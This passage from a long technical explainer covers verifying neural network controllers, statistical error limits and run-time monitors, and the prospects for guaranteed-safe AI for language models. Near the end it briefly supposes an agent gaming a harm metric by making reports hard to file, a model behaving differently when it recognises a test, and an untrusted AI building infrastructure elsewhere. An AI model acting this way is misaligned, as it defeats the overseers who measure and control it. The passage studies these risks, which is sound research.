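Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the old position and velocity. The car's next position is then the change in the wind, minus twice the latest sensor error, plus the previous sensor error, plus the network's deviation from *r* − 2*s*. Its distance from the centre is therefore less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3. The next reading is within 3.25, so the condition applies again at the following step, and so on at every later step.

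| Part of the claim | Status | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The network satisfies the condition | Proved by a network verifier | Run a second verifier on the deployed file |
| Any network that satisfies it keeps the car within 3 units of the centre | Proved in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof | Run the theorem prover again |
| The sensor is off by at most 0.25 | Assumed, until someone measures it | Compare readings with surveyed positions |
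| The wind changes by at most 1 per step | Assumed | Compare with wind records from the road |
| The equations of motion are right | Assumed | Compare predicted and recorded positions |

The link between the first two rows also needs checking. Daggitt and colleagues use Vehicle, a specification language and set of tools. According to *Vehicle* (2024), the paper that introduced it, the theorem prover has to accept, without checking, Vehicle's result that the network meets its specification. A bug in the network verifier could therefore go unnoticed in the final proof.

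### Why most specification files contain only part of the claim

A VNN-LIB file covers only the first row of that table, and even this part is easy to get wrong. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that the one-line definition of robustness becomes a couple of thousand lines for a small image. The engineer must also negate the requirement by hand, because the file describes a counterexample. For example, if two outputs must both stay below 0.5, a counterexample is an input for which the first *or* the second reaches 0.5. If the engineer writes "and" instead, the verifier looks only for inputs where both reach 0.5, and it can return "verified" for a network that always breaks one of the limits.

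The file also omits any processing of the inputs before they reach the network. Alberti and colleagues note that programs often rescale inputs at run time. Suppose an engineer divides speeds by 40 m/s and proves a property for scaled speeds from 0 to 1. If the deployed program divides by 30 instead, a speed of 36 m/s becomes 1.2, which the proof doesn't cover.

As Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, version 2.0 of the format accepts nonlinear operations and several networks, and it also lets a file declare several copies of one network and refer to neurons inside it. The format now has a precise mathematical meaning, which they checked with a theorem prover. Engineers have to declare what kind of numbers the proof is about. If they choose "real", they allow the verifier to ignore rounding and acknowledge that the result may not hold on the deployed network, as in the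 floating-point failures described earlier.

Roy and colleagues write that version 1.0 had the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0, including multiplication, but Alberti and colleagues describe it as linear only. Version 1.0 never had a formal syntax, and tools adopted incompatible variants of it. Version 2.0 still relies on ONNX, the usual file format for networks, and ONNX's operations lack a formal definition. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but it had not announced a release date by May 2026.

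Version 2.0 could express the 20-step lane example as 20 copies of the network, joined by equations for the vehicle's movement. But the language cannot express differential equations, probabilities or unlimited time. Closed-loop benchmarks have no standard format. Sasaki and colleagues report that ARCH-COMP shares its environment models as ordinary program code and its specifications in a plain text file. They suggest a format that would also record the control period and how the controller connects to the physical system. Such details can matter. For example, the verdict on the pendulum changed when one tool assumed continuous feedback.

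Two platforms let engineers write requirements at a higher level. One of them, CAISAR, developed by Alberti and colleagues, translates one specification for nine verification tools, so a reviewer can easily check a result with a second tool. It can also express properties that involve two networks, for example that a compressed network's output stays within 0.125 of the original's. If a verifier doesn't support such a property, CAISAR builds part of the specification into the network.

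Vehicle connects to fewer verifiers but covers more of the system. It turns one specification into a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and definitions for a theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind claim in four theorem provers and also proved the safety of a continuously changing medical device in one of them. By contrast, Teuber and colleagues had to combine their network proof and their control proof by hand.

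### How small error rates add up over a horizon

Suppose the limit of 0.25 on the sensor error comes from measurements, and the error stays within it 99.9% of the time. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one larger error is therefore at most 200 × 0.1% = 20%, so the proof applies to at least 80% of runs. The same calculation applies to a learned set of camera images that contains the real image 99.9% of the time.

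Assuming that errors are independent hardly helps, because 0.999²⁰⁰ is only 81.9%. The true share of safe runs may be much higher than the proof establishes, since one larger error pushes the car off the road only if the wind and the network are also close to their limits.

For a 99% guarantee over 200 steps, the chance of a larger error at each step can be at most 0.01/200, so the limit must hold 99.995% of the time. To establish this with 95% confidence from *n* independent samples without an error, one needs

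0.99995ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives an *n* of about 60,000. Consecutive readings in one run are not independent, so this means taking one randomly chosen step from each of 60,000 runs.

Even then, the union bound on the chance of a larger error reaches 100% after 20,000 steps, which is 33 minutes for a car that decides ten times a second. A barrier function may prove safety for unlimited time, but if that proof relies on an error limit that holds with only 99.995% probability at each step, the combined guarantee covers only a limited time.

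### Treating a whole run as one sample

Much of this data is needed because each step is estimated separately. An engineer can instead record the largest error in each run. If that error stays within the limit in 299 independent runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that it will do so in at least 99% of new runs, by the same calculation as for the recorded transitions for a learned environment model. The 299 runs contain 59,800 steps, almost the same number as before, but the steps within a run no longer have to be independent.

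Conformal prediction uses such data to choose the limit itself. Given *N* calibration runs and an allowed failure rate α, it sorts the runs by their largest error, from smallest to largest, and sets the limit to the largest error of the run in position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 runs and α = 1%, that is the 99th run, so the limit is the largest error in any of them. By the same reasoning as for the fastest of 51 drives, a new run has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

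*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers moved away from separate limits for each step. With *T* steps, each limit must hold with probability 1 − α/*T*, which makes the limits very loose. In the example, this approach would need 19,999 runs to produce even a finite limit.

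| Method for 99% over 200 steps | Data needed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, separate steps | 60,000 independent steps without an error | 95% confidence in the 99% |
| Fixed limit, whole runs | 299 runs without an error | 95% confidence in the 99% |
| Conformal limit for each step | 19,999 runs | 99% on average over calibration sets |
| Conformal limit for whole runs | 99 runs | 99% on average over calibration sets |

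The last two rows are weaker guarantees. If many engineers each collected 99 runs, their limits would hold for 99% of new runs on average, but 37% of the engineers would have a limit that holds for fewer than 99% of new runs. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that their own limit holds for at least 99% of new runs needs 299 runs.

The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends conformal prediction partly because it makes no assumptions about the learned component or the shape of the data distribution. The method does assume that calibration runs and future runs are exchangeable. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) adds that data used to train a predictor must not also be used to calibrate it, because errors on training data tend to be smaller than errors on new data.

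The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If it rains in 5% of runs, a 99% guarantee can hold even though one rainy run in five exceeds the limit. Engineers who need a guarantee for rain have to calibrate separately on rainy runs. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses whole-run limits of this kind, and its guarantee covers only the sampling times and doesn't apply to a particular state or history.

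A single limit can also be needlessly loose. Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions, give each its own limit and use these limits in a reachability analysis. Suppose the second vehicle's steering error can reach 0.12 m within half a metre of the centre, but only 0.05 m elsewhere. With one limit of 0.12 m, the proof for the whole lane fails. With two limits, the vehicle is at most 0.57 m from the centre after a step from the inner region and at most 0.95 m after a step from the outer one, so it always stays in the lane. Geng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with a camera and a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. The reachable sets were much smaller than with limits that vary only over time.

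If engineers can collect 299 complete runs, they could also just count the unsafe ones. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for a policy combined with a safety filter. If none of the 299 runs is unsafe, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of runs would be safe. Allowing one unsafe run raises the number needed for the same guarantee to 473. Engineers must fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high.

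Unlike counting, the combined method needs an environment model, but it can treat some uncertainties as worst cases. In the crosswind example, the proof covers every pattern of wind within the limit, including patterns that would almost never occur in 299 runs. The estimated sensor limit must then hold for those patterns too, which it may not if strong gusts shake the sensor.

### When a new policy makes old measurements invalid

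Marzari and colleagues point out that a learned environment model needs new samples when the controller changes, because a policy influences which states it encounters. Measured error limits have the same weakness, so developers would have to collect all the runs in the table above again after retraining a policy.

Even using the measurements can cause this problem. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how developers usually train predictors of other agents' movements with a controller that ignores uncertainty. When they deploy one that accounts for the predicted uncertainty, it behaves differently, so the other agents do too.

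Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, try to carry the guarantee over from one policy to the next. In their example, a car predicts a pedestrian's path and keeps clear of a zone around it. They run the current policy and use the data to find a radius *q* that contains the pedestrian's real path often enough. Before changing the policy, they enlarge the zone to

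*q* + β × (the largest change in any of the car's actions)

where β bounds how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond. If *q* is 1.2 m, β is 2 and no action changes by more than 0.1, the new radius is 1.4 m. They then collect data with the new policy and repeat.

The method needs a safe policy to start from and a known limit on how sharply people react to the car. That limit is hard to justify, and β can become very large over long horizons. If a small difference in position can grow by 5% a step, it can grow 17,000-fold over 200 steps. To guarantee 99% with 95% confidence, the method also needs about 15,000 runs for each new policy, because its formula uses a looser inequality than the exact count. It therefore suits short plans and small updates better than retraining a whole network.

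### Finding rules that never apply and states that no proof covers

A simple mistake in the precondition can also make a proof vacuous. If an engineer swaps the lower and upper limits on one input, no input satisfies the precondition and every network passes. A reviewer can detect this by removing the condition on the outputs and using the verifier to search for an input that satisfies the remaining conditions. If no such input exists, the rule never applies.

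Another test is to run the verifier on a network that should fail. Suppose the crosswind controller always outputs 0. With readings of 3.25 and −3.25, the left side of the condition is 9.75, above the limit of 1.25, so the verifier should report a violation. If it reports "verified", the specification or the tool is faulty. For a learned rule, the reviewer can try a network with a fault the rule should catch, such as an Aurora-like controller that always lowers its sending rate.

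Finding uncovered states requires recordings of the deployed policy. The reviewer counts how many recorded inputs fall inside the precondition and measures errors only among those, a step missing from AutoSpec's certificate. In the crosswind example, the proof shows that every reading stays within the precondition, but image classifiers have no such proof. Cordeiro and colleagues report that engineers usually specify small regions around the training images instead, which can exclude nearly all new images, as happened with handwritten digits.

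### Changing the environment model and running the proof again

The crosswind proof has no slack. If the sensor error can reach 0.3 instead of 0.25, the bound on the car's position becomes 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 1.25 = 3.15, and the proof fails. If a verifier could show that this network deviates by less than 1, rather than 1.25, the proof would tolerate sensor errors up to a third of a unit, provided that the network's condition also holds for readings up to 3.33.

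A reviewer should find this breaking point for each assumption and compare it with the uncertainty in the measurements. If the measured sensor error is 0.24 and the measurement is only accurate to within 0.02, a breaking point of 0.25 is too close. The reviewer should also try a different control period, a delay between decision and action, and a disturbance that varies instead of staying constant.

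The reviewer also has to combine the uncertainties. If the sensor limit fails in at most 1% of runs and a learned model of the car's movement fails in at most 1%, at least one of them may fail in up to 2% of runs. If each 1% estimate has 95% confidence, the confidence that both are right may be only 90%.

### Monitoring the assumptions in use

Some assumptions can fail long after the review, for example when a sensor wears out. A run-time monitor checks them while the system operates, but it can often observe them only indirectly. The crosswind car doesn't measure the wind, but its velocity is known, so the monitor can predict each reading from the last one and attribute the difference to wind and sensor error. If all the assumptions hold, this difference changes by at most 2 from one step to the next, with up to 1 from the wind and up to 1 from the three sensor errors involved.

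A change of more than 2 proves that some assumption is false, but a smaller change doesn't prove that they all hold. For example, if the sensor is perfect and the wind changes by 1.8, the monitor raises no alarm, even though the car can end up almost 3.05 units from the centre, outside the proved region.

Learned monitors have a similar weakness. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses conformal prediction to limit how often a monitor raises a false alarm when conditions match those in calibration, but this doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm would meet the limit and miss every failure, so developers also need to test monitors on real or simulated failures.

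Monitoring can also reveal a gradual change. Suppose a claim allows the sensor error to exceed its limit in 1% of runs. If the error exceeds the limit in three of the next 50 runs, the claim is probably out of date, because three or more such runs would occur only 1.4% of the time if the rate were still 1%.

The response to an alarm needs its own proof. By the time the crosswind monitor detects a gust, the wind has already moved the car, possibly outside the region where the original proof applies. An emergency stop has to be safe from that position and at the car's current speed, even if the sensor is faulty.

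## Whether the procedure can be applied to general-purpose AI systems

The crosswind claim concerns a small network, two sensor readings and a few lines of mechanics. A language model that writes software or uses the internet is vastly larger, accepts almost any text, and affects people and computers that nobody has described mathematically. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that safety-critical AI systems should carry quantitative guarantees all the same. Their proposal has three parts:

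- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. It is an environment model on a larger scale.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier issues a certificate, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

They use "verifier" more loosely than the competitions do. The certificate may be a proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches the true bound as computation increases. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and want at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. At that level, one knows after finite computation how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked. Standard test suites are level 2, and automated attacks that ignore the system's internal states are level 4.

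### What an agent would need

One example is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The table compares it with an agent that uses the internet for its owner.

| Part | Translating code | Using the internet |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Limits on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do | How people and other computers respond to the agent |
| Safety specification | The new program behaves like the old one and has no vulnerability of the listed kinds | A definition of harm to anyone affected |
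| Verifier | A proof about one program | A bound on the risk of a whole series of actions |

Translation is a convenient case because the old program supplies most of the specification. For new code, somebody has to write the specification. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but the program could still send the list to a stranger unless the specification also restricts its side effects.

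Specifying that a program does no damage elsewhere is harder still. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson, imagines a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in an old database server. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the code of every server the program might contact.

General-purpose AI systems also operate at a much larger scale. In the 2026 closed-loop competition, no controller had more than a thousand neurons or 12 inputs, and the CartPole proof covered 500 decisions. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British research programme, cites a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. A language model chooses one token at a time. Assuming ten tokens per line, the finished code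 alone took about 160,000 decisions, each of which could depend on thousands of earlier tokens.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools. He also says that proofs about exact real numbers are irrelevant to networks that compute with rounded numbers. Size is the stronger objection, because verifiers such as PyRAT can account for rounding.

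### Modelling people and biology

Dalrymple and colleagues want a DNA synthesis system to verify that the risk of harmful uses of each sequence stays below a conservative bound. Dickson objects that predicting how a new virus affects a person would require physically simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 simulated 20 minutes in a single minimal cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need starting data that we don't have. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would need about a million times as much. For a chatbot's answer, the modeller also doesn't know whose mind to simulate, because the reader may post the answer anywhere.

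One reply is to ask narrower questions. A commenter on the essay points out that Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Comparing an order with a list of known pathogens requires no model of the body, but it misses any pathogen not on the list. This answers Dickson's objection for the narrow proposal but not for the broad one.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people conservatively, by listing a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. The set has to be large enough to include what people actually do, and the verifier has to prove safety for every behaviour in it, as the VerticalCAS specification requires for every choice the pilot may make. But if the model allows the reader of an email to do anything at all, it includes readers who use the email to cause harm, and only an agent that sends no emails can pass.

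They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would need to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs only one plan that works and can choose a predictable one, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the AI might do.

### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world. One could instead require a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. An easily measured substitute for harm can fail once an AI optimises for it. For example, an agent could satisfy "no user reports any harm" by making reports difficult to file. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead when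 presented out of context, so a specification that forbids only false statements would allow it.

The proponents reply that an engineer can often define harm for one application, or state a requirement on the whole system, as Seshia and colleagues recommended for vehicles. An engineer could also set a stricter condition than necessary, such as requiring the AI to have no incentive to influence anything outside its task. That may suit a system that only proves theorems, but an agent that books travel or negotiates has to influence other people. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. Roy and Huang's learner does this for short formulas, but a person still has to judge each case.

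Some researchers look for limits that no engineering could remove. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system can't be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, if safe means that it never makes a false claim, trusted means that it is assumed to be safe, and generally intelligent means that it always matches or exceeds human capability. The result depends on "never" and "always", so it doesn't rule out a useful system that sometimes declines to answer. It also covers only one kind of harm, false claims. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* describes ongoing work to prove that even simple forms of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, yet current tools settle many useful cases.

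### Proofs about a model and outcomes in the world

Dickson gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software had no internal bugs of certain kinds. They proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. On those figures, removing every software fault would reduce the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint about world models. He thinks they only move the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather have developers study the threats directly.

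Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every argument for safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least states them where others can challenge them. Uncertainty can then be part of the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, and the AI provably meets the specification relative to the model, the specification holds in reality with probability at least

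(1 − ε)ⁿ

Small error rates add up over many actions, as they did for the sensor on the car in a crosswind. If an agent takes 1,000 actions with an independent error rate of ε = 0.1% per action, the chance that all of them are free of error is only 37%. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend deploying systems for short periods, monitoring whether the world model still holds, and keeping a trustworthy backup system.

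Dickson writes that most advocates hope for guaranteed failure rates of 0%. This overstates the 2024 proposal, whose definition accepts bounds on probability. But someone has to measure ε, and measure it again whenever the agent changes, such as when a controller is retrained.

### Checking the output instead of the AI

The proponents' best answer to the size of language models is to verify what the network produces instead of the network itself. Omohundro, one of the proposal's 17 authors, explains in the comments on Dickson's essay that an untrusted AI would produce a program or design with a proof that it meets its goals, and a trusted program would check the proof. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. The AI can have any number of parameters, and undecidability matters less because the AI can discard any program it fails to prove correct.

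The procedure works when the specification is about the output itself, as it is for a compiler, a chip design or a cryptographic protocol. Whether an email is harmful, however, depends on what people do after reading it.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general AI safe. Ordinary software is unlikely to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will still want networks for those tasks. He adds that users can turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action, taking that action and repeating. Omohundro has the more limited aim of creating software, hardware and cryptography that an attacking AI cannot break. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem.

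### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple began at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with £59 million. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let frontier AI work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials only under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with such guarantees.

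In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon, and that he would probably have selected none of the teams that applied. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, writes that ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into tools for formal modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

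ARIA then dropped the second phase of its physical applications. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. In a further call, opened in September 2026, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles while a separate partner attacks each verified system. In August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active, including one on the formal certification of AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027.

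The programme therefore now concentrates on verifying what AI systems write. Its critics find this use the most credible, but ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of adoption. ARIA never tried the full gatekeeper, so the change doesn't show that the gatekeeper would have failed.

The new aim has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann notes that the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this. A proof checker is harder for an AI to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But as AI takes over writing the proofs, the main danger becomes errors in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to find.

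### Proofs built from an understanding of the network

Two other lines of research try to verify the network itself without searching through all its neuron phases. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, starts from an explanation of how a network computes its answer. The researchers trained one-layer, attention-only transformers to return the largest of *K* numbers, then proved lower bounds on how often the answer is right.

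The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. If the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. If someone has worked out that the attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a program can check these two steps on the weights without running the network on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A better explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter computation, so the bound also measures how good the explanation is.

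The method fails on whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained terms could each change this lead by 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to assume that they all reduce the lead, by a total of 1, so it fails. Gross and colleagues call these leftovers "structureless errors" and identify the way they compound as a key obstacle. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies to the output. They left larger models with more kinds of layers to future work.

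### Estimates that give up proof

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical one, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, works on such arguments. Its heuristic explanations derive an estimate from the network's weights, treating unexplained quantities as random. In the example, if each of the 100 terms is equally likely to help or hurt, independently of the others, their total is usually about 0.1 in either direction, and the chance that it reaches −0.5 is less than one in a million. But if training has made the terms act in the same direction, as with the steering network that always drifted left, the estimate is badly wrong, with no sign of the error.

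The centre's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tests this approach on plain layered networks. One can estimate an average without running the network. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the ReLU's average output as 0.399. One can pass such summaries from layer to layer. The researchers report, from both theory and experiments, that their method needs substantially less computation than random sampling to estimate the average loss.

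Those networks were very wide and still had their random starting weights. Treating unknown quantities as random is most reasonable before training has introduced any structure. The researchers hope further work will help with losses dominated by rare events, where sampling is least efficient. Neither approach has yet provided assurance for a trained language model of practical size. The compact proofs are sound but cover a toy task, while the estimates apply to wider networks but provide no guarantee for any individual network.

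### What a certificate for a language model can say

The transformer proofs described earlier cover small changes to one sentence or the output of a single attention head. To assess the behaviour of a whole model, researchers have used statistical methods. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) estimates how likely a fixed agentic model is to produce a rare event in response to one given input. It cites an earlier method that alters a network's internal activations and needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate harmful-output probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

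That method uses importance sampling. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered version gives it half the time. The altered version is 5,000 times as likely to give the answer, so each occurrence counts as 1/5,000. The average is then 0.5/5,000, which is the original 1 in 10,000. However, the original model may give other harmful answers that the altered version almost never gives. A limited sample will probably miss those, and the estimate will be too low. The result is an estimate for one prompt, with no guarantee about others.

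Plain sampling can give a statistical guarantee about a stated mix of prompts. By the same calculation as for the 299 runs, showing that the rate of harmful answers is at most one in a million takes about 3 million independent conversations with no harmful answer. This assumes that the judge recognises every harmful answer and that future conversations come from the same mix. The second assumption can fail because users can search for prompts that cause failures, and a model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.
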